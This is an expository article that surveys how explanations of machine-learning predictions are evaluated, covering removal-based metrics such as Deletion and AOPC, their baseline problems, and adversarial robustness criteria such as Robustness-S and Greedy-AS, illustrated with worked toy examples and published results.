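# Judging explanations of model predictions by robustness tests and formal guarantees

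## What is being explained, and what does it mean to attack or verify a model?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, into a prediction. Modern models compute that prediction from millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why a model made a prediction just by looking at those numbers. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain these predictions, most often by identifying the parts of one input that mattered for one prediction.

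The many methods for explaining predictions can contradict one another on the same model and input, and judging them has become a research problem in itself. *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), found 362 publications that proposed ways to measure the quality of an explanation and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Few of the metrics have a clear threshold for what counts as good. For years, a common test was to delete the features an explanation highlighted and measure how the model's score changed. Newer criteria draw on robustness research, which studies how small a change to an input can alter a prediction, and on formal verification, which proves statements about every input in a region.

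### One prediction and its explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces its method with the example of a model that reads a patient's history and predicts flu. The explanation is a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows of medicine and decide whether to act on the prediction.

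In the same paper, a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism got 94% of unseen posts right. But the list explaining its prediction for one post highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the model had learned a quirk of the message headers.

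That diagnosis holds only if the list reflects what the model actually computes, a property researchers call fidelity or faithfulness. A reader cannot check this just by looking at the list because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, when an explanation looks odd, the fault may lie with the model or with the method that explained it.

Some vocabulary makes the problem exact. A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed list of classes to every possible input. The features are the input's separate components: symptoms in a patient record, columns in a table, pixels in an image, words in a text. An instance is one particular input together with the class that the classifier gives it. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, work with a toy classifier small enough to check by hand. It has three features, x1, x2 and x3, each of which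 can be any real number, and two classes:

- class 1 if 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3
- class 0 otherwise

Their instance is the point (1, 1, 1), which belongs to class 1.

### From scores to sets

A feature attribution gives every input feature an importance score for one prediction. The scores can be positive or negative, as in the flu example. Five explainers recur in the literature, and four of them produce such scores or something close to them.

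LIME, the method behind the flu example, makes altered copies of the input by switching off parts of it and records the model's output on each copy. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, counting the copies nearest the original most heavily. The user sees a short list of features, each with a positive or negative weight.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which gives each feature of an input one number. The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output on that input and its expected output. Each number is the change in the expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

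Integrated Gradients also gives one number per feature. The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on a baseline input, such as an all-black image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) compute them by accumulating the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, along the straight line from the baseline to the input.

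*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a heat map of the image regions that support a chosen class. It computes the map from gradients at the last convolutional layer of an image network, so the map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for one widely used network. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights only the cat.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) outputs an if-then rule. In one example, the rule is that if a review contains the words "not" and "bad", the model rates it positive. The method samples similar sentences that keep both words, and accepts the rule only if, with high probability, the prediction stays the same for at least 95% of such sentences.

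Two carefully derived scoring methods can disagree even on a very simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change in output to the first number, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input. Averaging over orderings, as SHAP does, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, and the scores themselves don't show which is better.

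Scores are also awkward to test, because "this feature has importance 0.3" doesn't directly predict how the model will behave. Sets of features are easier to test. The relevant set contains the features that an explanation names as responsible for the prediction, and the irrelevant set contains all the others. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) turns any attribution into a relevant set by sorting the features from highest score to lowest and taking the top K. For the flu patient, K = 2 gives sneezing and headache. The user's choice of K is arbitrary, so Hsieh and colleagues repeat their measurements for sets that hold from 5% to 45% of the features. The conversion loses information. Two methods with quite different scores but the same top K become indistinguishable, and a feature with a large negative score, like the missing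 fatigue, drops to the bottom of the list unless the sort ignores the sign.

### Necessary features and sufficient features

A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if keeping those features fixed preserves the prediction when the others change. It is necessary if changing those features changes the prediction. A set can have one property without the other. Suppose a rule diagnoses flu when a patient sneezes or has a headache, and a patient has both symptoms. Sneezing is sufficient for the diagnosis but not necessary, because the headache alone would also lead to it. If the rule instead requires both symptoms, each is necessary but not sufficient by itself.

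Both definitions leave open what "change" means, and much of the disagreement between criteria comes from this. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) keeps the features in a set S at their values, draws the remaining features at random from a reference distribution, and averages the model's output. S is sufficient if this average lies within a chosen tolerance of the original output. S is necessary if randomising S while fixing the other features brings the average output within the tolerance of the average when every feature is random. Under these definitions, a small sufficient set can fail to be necessary if the features outside it also carry important information. Ribeiro and colleagues also sample, but measure how often the predicted class stays the same. Huang and Marques-Silva start from the much stricter requirement behind abductive explanations,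 that the class must stay the same for every value the other features could take. Hsieh and colleagues look for the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) measured how far necessity and sufficiency diverge in language models. They gave 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 fields, to eight configurations of Claude, GPT and Gemini models. For each profile, the model had to pick one of 13 financial advisors and name the three fields that had most influenced its choice. To score a field for necessity, they swapped its value for a very different one and counted how often the chosen advisor changed over three trials. To score it for sufficiency, they kept the field, marked the other 17 as unknown, and counted how often the model still picked the same advisor.

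The two scores ranked the named fields differently. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 depending on the model. In a second task, where the models rated how risky a prompt was, agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.87. The models' lists were also incomplete. In 57.6% of the advisor responses, a field the model had left out scored higher for necessity than the lowest-scoring field it had named.

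Part of the gap may come from the method, since a profile with 17 blanks resembles no real client. Pawar and colleagues avoided blanks in the advisor task's necessity test because missing information can sway the recommendation by itself. Removal-based metrics, which replace features with a baseline value such as black or zero and measure the change in output, have the same problem.

### Small changes and adversarial examples

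One way to avoid this problem is to keep the changes small, as measured by a norm, which assigns a single number to the size of a change. For p of 1 or more, the lp norm raises the absolute change in each feature to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. The usual choices are l1, l2 and two special cases, l0, which counts the features that changed, and l-infinity, which is the largest change to any one feature. The table shows all four norms for changes to a grey image of 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1.

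| Norm | What it measures | Every pixel changes by 0.01 | One pixel changes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of features changed | 10,000 | 1 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 100 | 1 |
| l2 | straight-line (Euclidean) distance | 1 | 1 |
| l-infinity | largest single change | 0.01 | 1 |

The two changes, a faint shift across the whole picture and a single dot, are equally large under l2. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm matches human perception perfectly. A statement about robustness therefore means little unless the norm is specified.

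The perturbation radius, written epsilon, is the largest change that a test or guarantee allows, measured in the stated norm. An adversarial example is an input within that radius of the original that the model classifies differently. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a change too faint to see could alter an image network's prediction. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different data. Random noise of the same size is a much weaker test. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy describe adversarial changes as intentionally worst-case. They attribute the networks' vulnerability to their largely linear behaviour, which lets many tiny changes add up.

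Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a proof for convolutional networks with random weights. Their network outputs one number, and the sign of that number decides between two classes. With high probability three things hold:

1. The output at the given input is no further from zero than some constant a.
2. The gradient there has length at least C.
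3. The gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within distance 2a/C.

The slope is therefore at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C moves the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. For an input with d values, most of them not close to zero, this distance is on the order of the input's length divided by the square root of d. With 10,000 pixels, that is about one percent of the input's length, up to a constant factor. Networks in use have trained weights, unlike those in the proof, which also assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. The proof therefore shows how natural the weakness is but does not measure it in any deployed model.

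### What an attack shows and what a verifier shows

The size of the smallest harmful change to an instance is its distance to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Computing this distance exactly is intractable for modern networks, so researchers look for upper and lower bounds on it.

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most weakens the current prediction, and moves it back whenever it leaves the allowed radius. If the attack finds an adversarial example at distance 0.8, anyone can confirm the new class by running the model on that input, so 0.8 is an upper bound on the smallest change that alters the prediction. The attack may have missed a closer example, however. If it finds no adversarial example, that doesn't prove none exists, because it checks only a few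 of the infinitely many inputs within the radius.

A verifier analyzes all the inputs in a region together. It may prove that the region contains no adversarial example, return one, or give sound bounds on the model's output there, which are limits the output never crosses. If it proves that no adversarial example exists within 0.3, then 0.3 is a lower bound on the smallest harmful change, and the true value lies between 0.3 and 0.8. Sound bounds can also be too loose to show whether the region contains an adversarial example.

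Hsieh and colleagues chose projected gradient descent for their experiments because verifiers were too slow and often gave much looser estimates. Both attacks and verifiers can be restricted to part of an input. The attack does this by resetting the change to zero on every protected feature at each step. An explanation can therefore be tested by protecting its relevant set and attacking the other features. A successful attack refutes the claim that the relevant set suffices at that distance. Only a verifier can prove the claim, so a failed attack leaves it unproved.

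### Three things called "robust"

The word "robust" describes three different properties in this literature. The first is that the model's prediction is the same for every input within the perturbation radius. The second is that the prediction stays the same when the features in the explanation are fixed and only the remaining, irrelevant features can change. The first property implies the second at the same radius and norm, but a prediction without the first may still have the second if the right features are fixed. The second property concerns the explanation's fidelity, since it tests a claim about what the model computes.

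The third is explanation stability, which is how little an explanation's scores or relevant set change when the input changes slightly. Dembinsky and colleagues call this continuity and distinguish it from consistency, their term for getting the same explanation from repeated runs.

A stable prediction can have an unstable explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a one-feature network whose output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger inputs. The gradient is 1 at an input of 0.99 and 0 at an input of 1.01. If the gradient is used as the explanation, the feature is important at the first input and irrelevant at the second, even though the outputs differ by only 0.01. Conversely, a method that returns the same heat map for every image is perfectly stable but has no connection with the model.

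## Why did tests that remove features lose trust?

Removal-based metrics are based on the idea that a prediction should weaken when the features behind it are removed. But most models can't accept an input with missing parts, so every such test has to replace the removed features with a baseline value, and the choice of baseline can determine which explanation scores best.

### How removal tests produce a score

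Pixel flipping was one of the first such tests. In its original form it worked on black-and-white images and flipped pixels to the opposite value, starting with the ones the explanation ranked highest. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs:

1. Rank small regions of the image, each 9 by 9 pixels, from most to least relevant according to the heat map.
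2. Replace every pixel in the top region with a random colour and record the model's score for the class it originally predicted.
3. Move on to the next region, leaving the earlier ones replaced, until 100 regions (15.7% of the image) are gone.
4. Average the drop from the original score over all steps, counting the unaltered image as step zero, and then over all images.

The result is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, and a higher value is better. Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network until every pixel has a share of it, scored best.

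Many researchers instead graded heat maps by comparing them with boxes that people had drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that a network may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A heat map that highlights the road would then be right about the model but score badly. They proposed two tests that need no human judgement, deletion and insertion. Deletion sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, batch by batch, until the whole image is black. The probability of the predicted class is plotted against the fraction of pixels removed, and the score is the area under the curve. A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, so a large area is good.

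Suppose a photograph of a black dog consists of four equal patches: the dog's coat, its red collar, the lawn and the sky. The model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. An explanation ranks the patches collar, lawn, sky, coat, and blackening them in that order takes the probability to 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Each step covers a quarter of the image, and its height is the average of the probabilities before and after it:

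Deletion = 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10) = 0.325

The AOPC of the same curve is the average of the drops 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, which is 0.54.

AOPC, Deletion and Insertion use only the order of the features. A correlation score also uses the size of the attributions. The best known is µFidelity, which comes from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020). It draws many random subsets S of a fixed size and sets the features in each one to the baseline value. For every subset it compares the sum of the attribution scores aᵢ with the fall in the model's output f:

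µFidelity = correlation over S of ( Σ aᵢ for i in S, f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

If three features have scores of 4, 3 and 1, the three pairs have sums of 7, 5 and 4. If replacing those pairs lowers the output by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the correlation between the sums and the drops in output is 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match.

### The replacement value can decide the winner

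In the dog photograph, the coat is already black, so "removing" it by painting it black leaves the image unchanged. Suppose the model relies most on the coat, and a second explanation correctly ranks it first, followed by the collar, the lawn and the sky. The table compares the two explanations when the baseline value is black and when it is white.

| Patches replaced | Collar first, black | Coat first, black | Collar first, white | Coat first, white |
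|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.325 | 0.525 | 0.575 | 0.225 |

With black, the explanation that puts the dog last wins. With white, it loses badly.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that if a feature already equals the baseline value, adding it to the relevant set changes neither the Deletion nor the Insertion score, however much the model depends on it. A test with a black baseline therefore can't penalise an explanation for leaving out a dark dog. Other fillers have the same problem with different parts of an image. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues note in *Don't Lie to Me!* that a grey mask has no effect on grey pixels, so the test underestimates their importance. Blurring barely changes a part of the photograph that is already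 out of focus.

Some explainers, like the tests, ignore features that are already at the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by the feature's difference from the baseline, so a feature at the baseline always gets a score of zero. Hsieh and colleagues show that Shapley values, the averages over feature orderings behind SHAP, have the same flaw when they use a fixed baseline. An explanation computed with a black baseline may do well on a black-baseline test partly because both ignore black pixels.

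Hsieh and colleagues tested how much the choice of baseline matters on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. They compared nine ways of ranking pixels, including a random order. They removed between 5% and 45% of the pixels, replacing them with a brightness of 0 (black), 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 (white) or a random value. Every explainer that needed its own baseline always used zero. These are the Deletion scores for five of the rankings, averaged over 100 digits and rounded. The scale differs from that of the dog example, but lower is still better.

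| Ranking | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 66 | 116 | 271 | 482 | 648 | 213 |
| Integrated Gradients | 135 | 133 | 259 | 305 | 372 | 151 |
| Expected Gradients | 139 | 161 | 195 | 251 | 311 | 113 |
| Counterfactual | 841 | 354 | 91 | 89 | 101 | 138 |
| Random order | 453 | 426 | 393 | 451 | 496 | 312 |

SHAP was the best of the nine methods at a baseline of 0 but worse than a random order at 0.75 and 1. The counterfactual method, which looks for a few pixels whose change would alter the prediction, was the worst at 0 and the best from 0.5 upwards. Only the filler changed, while the network and the explanations stayed the same. On Insertion, where a higher score is better, Integrated Gradients had the top score of 803 at a baseline of 0 but fell to 207 at 1.

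The pattern was less clear on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. SHAP had the best Deletion score whether removed pixels were replaced with 0 or with random values. But with random values it also had the worst Insertion score of the nine, slightly below a random order. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's noisy maps had picked out meaningless pixels that disrupted the network's predictions. They had an interest in finding fault with removal, since they were proposing a rival test based on small adversarial changes. But the reversals on MNIST are large and involve explainers that other groups designed.

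### Masked images look like nothing the model was trained on

Photographs with blacked-out patches are out-of-distribution for a network trained on whole photographs, meaning that they are unlike its training data. If the network's score falls when patches are blacked out, the missing pixels may have carried the evidence for its prediction, or the unusual image may have disrupted the prediction. The Deletion score can't distinguish between these two causes.

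When Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the tests, they warned that if Insertion restores an oval region on a plain canvas, the network may classify the image as a balloon. They chose a blurred canvas for Insertion because it has fewer sharp edges, and this also raised every method's score. For Deletion they kept a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

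*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers Deletion because it starts from the original image, whereas the paper's version of Insertion starts from a black one. This argument supports only the early steps of Deletion, since the later ones also approach a black image. The paper also finds that sharp heat maps score better on Deletion, while spread-out maps score better on Insertion because they bring back more secondary detail. It uses this to explain why its own method dominates on Deletion while RISE, the explainer of Petsiuk and colleagues, does especially well on Insertion.

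Even an unaltered photograph can affect the result if it is too unlike the classifier's training data. Samek and colleagues used a classifier trained on MIT Places, a collection of scenes, to test heat maps on new images from that collection and on images from SUN397, another collection of scenes. On the MIT Places images, heat maps made from plain gradients at first did clearly better than a random order, but on SUN397 they did worse than random. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference to SUN397 images lying outside the classifier's training data. A photograph full of black squares is presumably even further outside that data.

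### Retraining removes one problem and adds another

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for RemOve And Retrain. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019), the tester computes a heat map for every training image and replaces the most relevant pixels, then trains a new model, with the same structure and starting weights, on the altered images. If the heat maps found the right pixels, the new model should be much less accurate. Because this model was trained on altered images, a loss of accuracy is better evidence that information was removed.

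The objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose every dog in the training data has both a collar and a tail, and the original model uses only the collar. A faithful heat map highlights the collar, so the tester removes the collar from every image. A new model trained on the edited images learns to use the tail and stays accurate, so the heat map gets a poor score even though it was faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues count ten publications that propose metrics based on retraining, and caution that retraining can alter the model in uncontrolled ways.

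ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to train a new model for each amount of removal. It grades an explanation method as a whole, so it can't be used to check whether a particular heat map is right. A variant that needs less computation trains the model on randomly masked inputs from the start, so the model has already been trained on inputs with missing features when an explanation is tested. This avoids the objection to retraining only if the developer deploys the model trained this way.

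### Researchers test the metrics

Nobody has an independent record of which pixels a large network used, so we can't verify directly whether a metric scores explanations correctly. Tomsett and colleagues instead borrowed an approach from psychological testing and checked whether the metrics' scores were consistent. Consistency is necessary for a metric to measure the right thing well, but it isn't sufficient.

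They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and graded four explainers plus an edge detector, which draws outlines without using the network. They used two metrics: AOPC, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first, and a correlation score that replaces one pixel at a time. The replacement was either the dataset's average colour or a random colour.

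They tested whether each metric ranked the explainers in the same order from image to image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means the rankings are no more consistent than chance. They also checked whether different metrics gave correlated scores to the same heat maps.

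Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics vary widely between images, depend on details such as the colour that replaces removed pixels, and are unreliable for individual heat maps. The metrics also didn't measure the same notion of fidelity. The study covers one small network, so the problem may be milder elsewhere. Averages over thousands of images may also be steadier than single grades, but someone deciding whether to trust one prediction needs a grade for that prediction's explanation.

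More careful measurement would not remove all of this disagreement. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that established metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of their examples, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from text classification. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the tester deletes the relevant set, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when the tester keeps only the relevant set, and should be low.

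Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict even on a short review. Suppose a model gives "awful plot, hardly brilliant" a 0.9 probability of being negative. The word "awful" alone also gets 0.9, and deleting it leaves 0.8. The word "hardly" alone gets 0.5, but deleting it removes the negation of "brilliant" and lowers the probability to 0.5. "Awful" has the better sufficiency because the probability changes less when only that word is kept (0 against 0.4). "Hardly" has the better comprehensiveness because the probability falls more when that word is deleted (0.4 against 0.1). Neither score contains a measurement error, so Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between metrics needs a justification from the setting. They apply this to US lenders, who must by law tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision.

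### How the removal side can reply

A removal test doesn't have to use a single baseline value. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, distinguish three ways to fill the gaps:

- A fixed baseline puts in the same value every time.
- The marginal approach averages the model's output over values drawn from other examples in the data.
- The conditional approach also averages, but draws only values that fit the features still present.

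For the flu patient, the marginal approach might replace a missing temperature with one from any patient, while the conditional approach might use only temperatures from patients who also sneeze and have a headache.

Conditional filling deals with the out-of-distribution problem because the completed inputs look like real ones. Lin and colleagues prove that if two models agree on every realistic input, they also agree after conditional removal. Fixed baselines and marginal filling give no such guarantee, since they can expose differences that appear only on unrealistic inputs. But conditional filling requires estimating which values fit, and Lin and colleagues call the procedures for doing so more complex and error-prone. Hsieh and colleagues add that using a generative model as the filler introduces its own bias. A good filler may also restore the removed evidence. For example, given a dog's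 head and legs, it will probably paint in a dog's coat.

A simpler approach is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients does this when computing the explanation, and its Deletion scores in the MNIST experiment ranged from 113 to 311, while SHAP's ranged from 66 to 648. Hsieh and colleagues point out that some bias remains, because features close to the typical baseline still get lower scores.

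Other repairs change the metric itself. A January 2026 journal review by Dembinsky and colleagues lists several. One divides the change in output by the size of the change to the input, to offset the effect of unfamiliar images. Another measures the area between the curve for removing the most relevant features first and the curve for removing the least relevant first. Shanklin and colleagues, writing in November 2026, ask evaluators to state which altered inputs they compare, what response counts in an explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. They don't offer a new score. Evaluators still have to choose a filler under all these proposals, but the choice is easier to see and contest.

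Removal has remained popular among people who design metrics. Of the 362 publications in the review, 75 propose a metric that uses the explanation to decide which features to remove or restore, as pixel flipping, Deletion and Insertion do. Only tests on datasets with known right answers have more, with 119. Another ten propose scores in the family of µFidelity. These figures count publications up to January 2025 that introduced a metric or a variant, and leave out the many that only used one, so they don't measure how often researchers rely on removal today. But Fel and colleagues describe a growing body of work that looks for small adversarial changes to the features instead of using fixed baselines.

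## How does an adversarial test score an explanation?

An adversarial test changes only some of the features and searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. If an explanation names the right features, a small change to them should be enough, while changing only the other features should require a much larger change. The test needs no baseline value because the search finds the replacement values.

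### Patches with a known effect

An early adversarial test added a region to the image that a correct explanation should highlight. In *Do Explanations Reflect Decisions?*, Lin, Shafiee and colleagues (2019) pasted adversarial patches onto photographs, using patterns designed to push a network towards one chosen class. If a patch makes the network classify a photograph of a suit as a cup, an explanation of "cup" should highlight the patch. Their score, Impact Coverage, is the area shared by the patch and the highlighted region, divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over images.

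For ordinary photographs they proposed a second measure, which removes the highlighted region and checks the effect:

Impact Score = share of images where (new class ≠ old class) or (new confidence ≤ 0.5 × old confidence)

A stricter version counts only changes in the predicted class. Four explainers were tested on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, using 410 photographs that the network classified correctly. The last column of the table gives the range over five patch sizes.

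| Explainer | Impact Score | Class changes only | Impact Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38.05% | 35.12% | 0.37–1.53% |
| SHAP | 44.15% | 40.24% | 2.87–3.53% |
| Expected Gradients | 51.22% | 47.80% | 1.80–2.57% |
| GSInquire | 76.10% | 50.73% | 13.90–20.02% |

GSInquire grew out of earlier work by two of the same researchers. Its 25-point lead over Expected Gradients shrinks to 3 points when only class changes count, so most of the lead depends on counting halved confidence as a success. The Impact Scores from the patch experiment also warrant some caution, because the strict score is usually slightly higher than the ordinary one. This is impossible if both scores cover the same images, since every class change counts towards both.

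The Impact Score still removes features, so it has the same baseline problem as Deletion. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) later reported Impact Scores for several implementations of LIME on a credit dataset.

### Robustness-S

Hsieh and colleagues replaced removal with small adversarial changes. They start from two assumptions:

1. If the important features stay fixed, changes to the other features have only a weak influence on the prediction.
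2. If only the important features can change, even a small change can easily alter the prediction.

Both assumptions refer to the same quantity, Robustness-S, which is the size of the smallest change, confined to a feature set S, that alters the prediction. For a model f and an input x:

Robustness-S = min ‖δ‖ₚ such that f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and δᵢ = 0 for every feature i outside S

An adversarial test gives an explanation two scores. The relevant-set threshold, which Hsieh and colleagues write as Robustness-Sr, is measured when only the relevant set can change, and it should be low. The irrelevant-set threshold is measured when only the irrelevant set can change, and it should be high.

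The toy classifier from earlier assigns class 1 if 0 < x1 < 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3. Suppose an explanation of its prediction for the instance (1, 1, 1) names x1 as the only relevant feature. If only x1 can change, the smallest change that alters the class is a decrease of just over 0.5, which brings 4·x1 below x2 + x3 = 2, so the relevant-set threshold is 0.5. If only x2 and x3 can change, their sum has to rise from 2 to just over 4, so the irrelevant-set threshold in the l1 norm is 2, however the increase is split between them.

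| Relevant set | Relevant-set threshold (lower is better) | Irrelevant-set threshold (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {x1} | 0.5 | 2 |
| {x2} | 2 | 0.5 |
| {x2, x3} | 2 | 0.5 |
| {x1, x2} | 0.5 | 2 |

The explanation {x1} scores better than {x2} on both criteria. Adding x2 to {x1} improves neither score, so the criteria don't by themselves penalise an unnecessary feature.

The irrelevant-set threshold measures a form of sufficiency, and the relevant-set threshold measures a form of necessity. An explanation can score well on one and badly on the other, as with the earlier flu rule, where either sneezing or a headache is enough for the diagnosis. If a patient has both symptoms and the explanation names only sneezing, changing the headache alone cannot alter the diagnosis, so the irrelevant-set threshold is infinite, the best possible score. Changing the sneezing alone cannot alter it either,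 so the relevant-set threshold is also infinite, which is the worst possible score for that threshold.

The thresholds depend on the units as well as the norm. If the toy classifier's x1 were recorded in tenths, its value would be 10 and would have to fall by 5 to change the class. The relevant-set threshold of {x1} would rise to 5, while that of {x2} would stay at 2, so {x2} would now score better on that criterion. Pixels all share one scale, but a patient record mixes ages, temperatures and blood counts. For such data, the choice of scale can decide the grade, much as a baseline value does in a removal test.

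To grade a full ranking of features, Hsieh and colleagues compute both thresholds for the top K features at several values of K, plot each threshold against K, and report the area under each curve. In the toy example, K can be 1 or 2. Ranking x1 first and x2 second gives areas of 0.5 for the relevant set and 2 for the irrelevant set. Reversing the two gives 1.25 for both sets, because the important feature, x1, comes second. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still uses the area under the relevant-set curve as a score.

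### Estimating the thresholds

The thresholds in the toy example follow from simple algebra, but Hsieh and colleagues use projected gradient descent to estimate the thresholds for a large network. The attack runs for 100 steps within a given radius and changes only the features in the set being tested. If it finds an adversarial example, they try a smaller radius, and if not, a larger one. The estimate is the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds.

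For text, the attack changes the embedding vectors, which are the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. To compute the relevant-set threshold for five keywords, it changes only the vectors of those five words. The altered vectors usually don't correspond to actual words.

### Greedy and Greedy-AS

Hsieh and colleagues also used the criteria to build explanations. For a given K, they looked for the set of K features with the highest irrelevant-set threshold or the lowest relevant-set threshold. There are far too many possible sets to try them all.

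Their simplest method, Greedy, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the single feature that most improves the threshold. It can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose that patches A, B and C are part of a larger image, and that the irrelevant-set threshold depends on which of them the explanation protects:

| Protected patches | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
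|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4 |

Protecting A alone doesn't help because the attack can go through B, and vice versa. The greedy method therefore picks C first, and with two patches it reaches a threshold of only 1.2. Protecting A and B instead would have raised the threshold to 3.

Greedy-AS (the letters stand for "aggregation score") instead considers how much each feature helps when it joins a random group of others. At every step it does the following:

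1. Draw random subsets S of the features not yet chosen.
2. Add each subset to the current relevant set Sr and estimate the resulting threshold, v(Sr ∪ S), with an attack.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the threshold from which features are in S.
4. Add the features with the best coefficients to the relevant set.

The regression chooses a constant c and one coefficient wᵢ per feature to minimise the total squared error:

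Σ over S of ( c + Σ wᵢ for i in S − v(Sr ∪ S) )²

If the regression used every possible subset, each coefficient would equal the feature's Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power from game theory. This value is the average change in the threshold when the feature is added, with every combination of the other unchosen features counted equally. In the example, adding patch A raises the threshold by 0 on its own, 2 with B, 0 with C, and 2.8 with both. A's Banzhaf value is therefore 1.2. B's is also 1.2, and C's is 0.4. Greedy-AS therefore starts with A or B, adds the other at the next step, and reaches the threshold of 3.

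In the experiments, Greedy-AS sampled 5,000 subsets at each step and then added 5% of the features. On MNIST, the regression reduced the area for the relevant set, where lower is better, from 171.56 with Greedy to 82.81 with Greedy-AS. A single regression without the repeated steps did almost as well on the relevant set, at 83.59, but worse on the irrelevant set, where higher is better, at 86.37 compared with 98.01 for Greedy-AS.

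All those attacks take time. Hsieh and colleagues report that their method takes 14 seconds to find the top 20% of pixels in an MNIST digit and 136 seconds for an ImageNet photograph, while a plain gradient takes a small fraction of a second. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Robustness* that the method didn't finish within hours with the default number of samples, and that they couldn't use it on chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels. Differences in hardware or settings may explain the gap.

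### Why 7 and not 9?

Robustness-S allows a change to any other class. A targeted explanation requires a change to one particular class t, so the condition f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) becomes f(x + δ) = t. The resulting explanation highlights the features that separate the predicted class from t. The targeted threshold cannot be lower than the ordinary one, because any δ that produces class t also changes the class.

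Hsieh and colleagues tried this on a handwritten 7. When they asked why it was not a 9, Greedy-AS highlighted a black area at the upper left, where white pixels would close the loop of a 9. When they asked why it was not a 2, the method highlighted the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would turn the 7 into a 2. In both cases the evidence for the 7 was the absence of white pixels, which a removal test with a black baseline can't detect because the highlighted pixels are already black.

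### Results on digits, photographs and text

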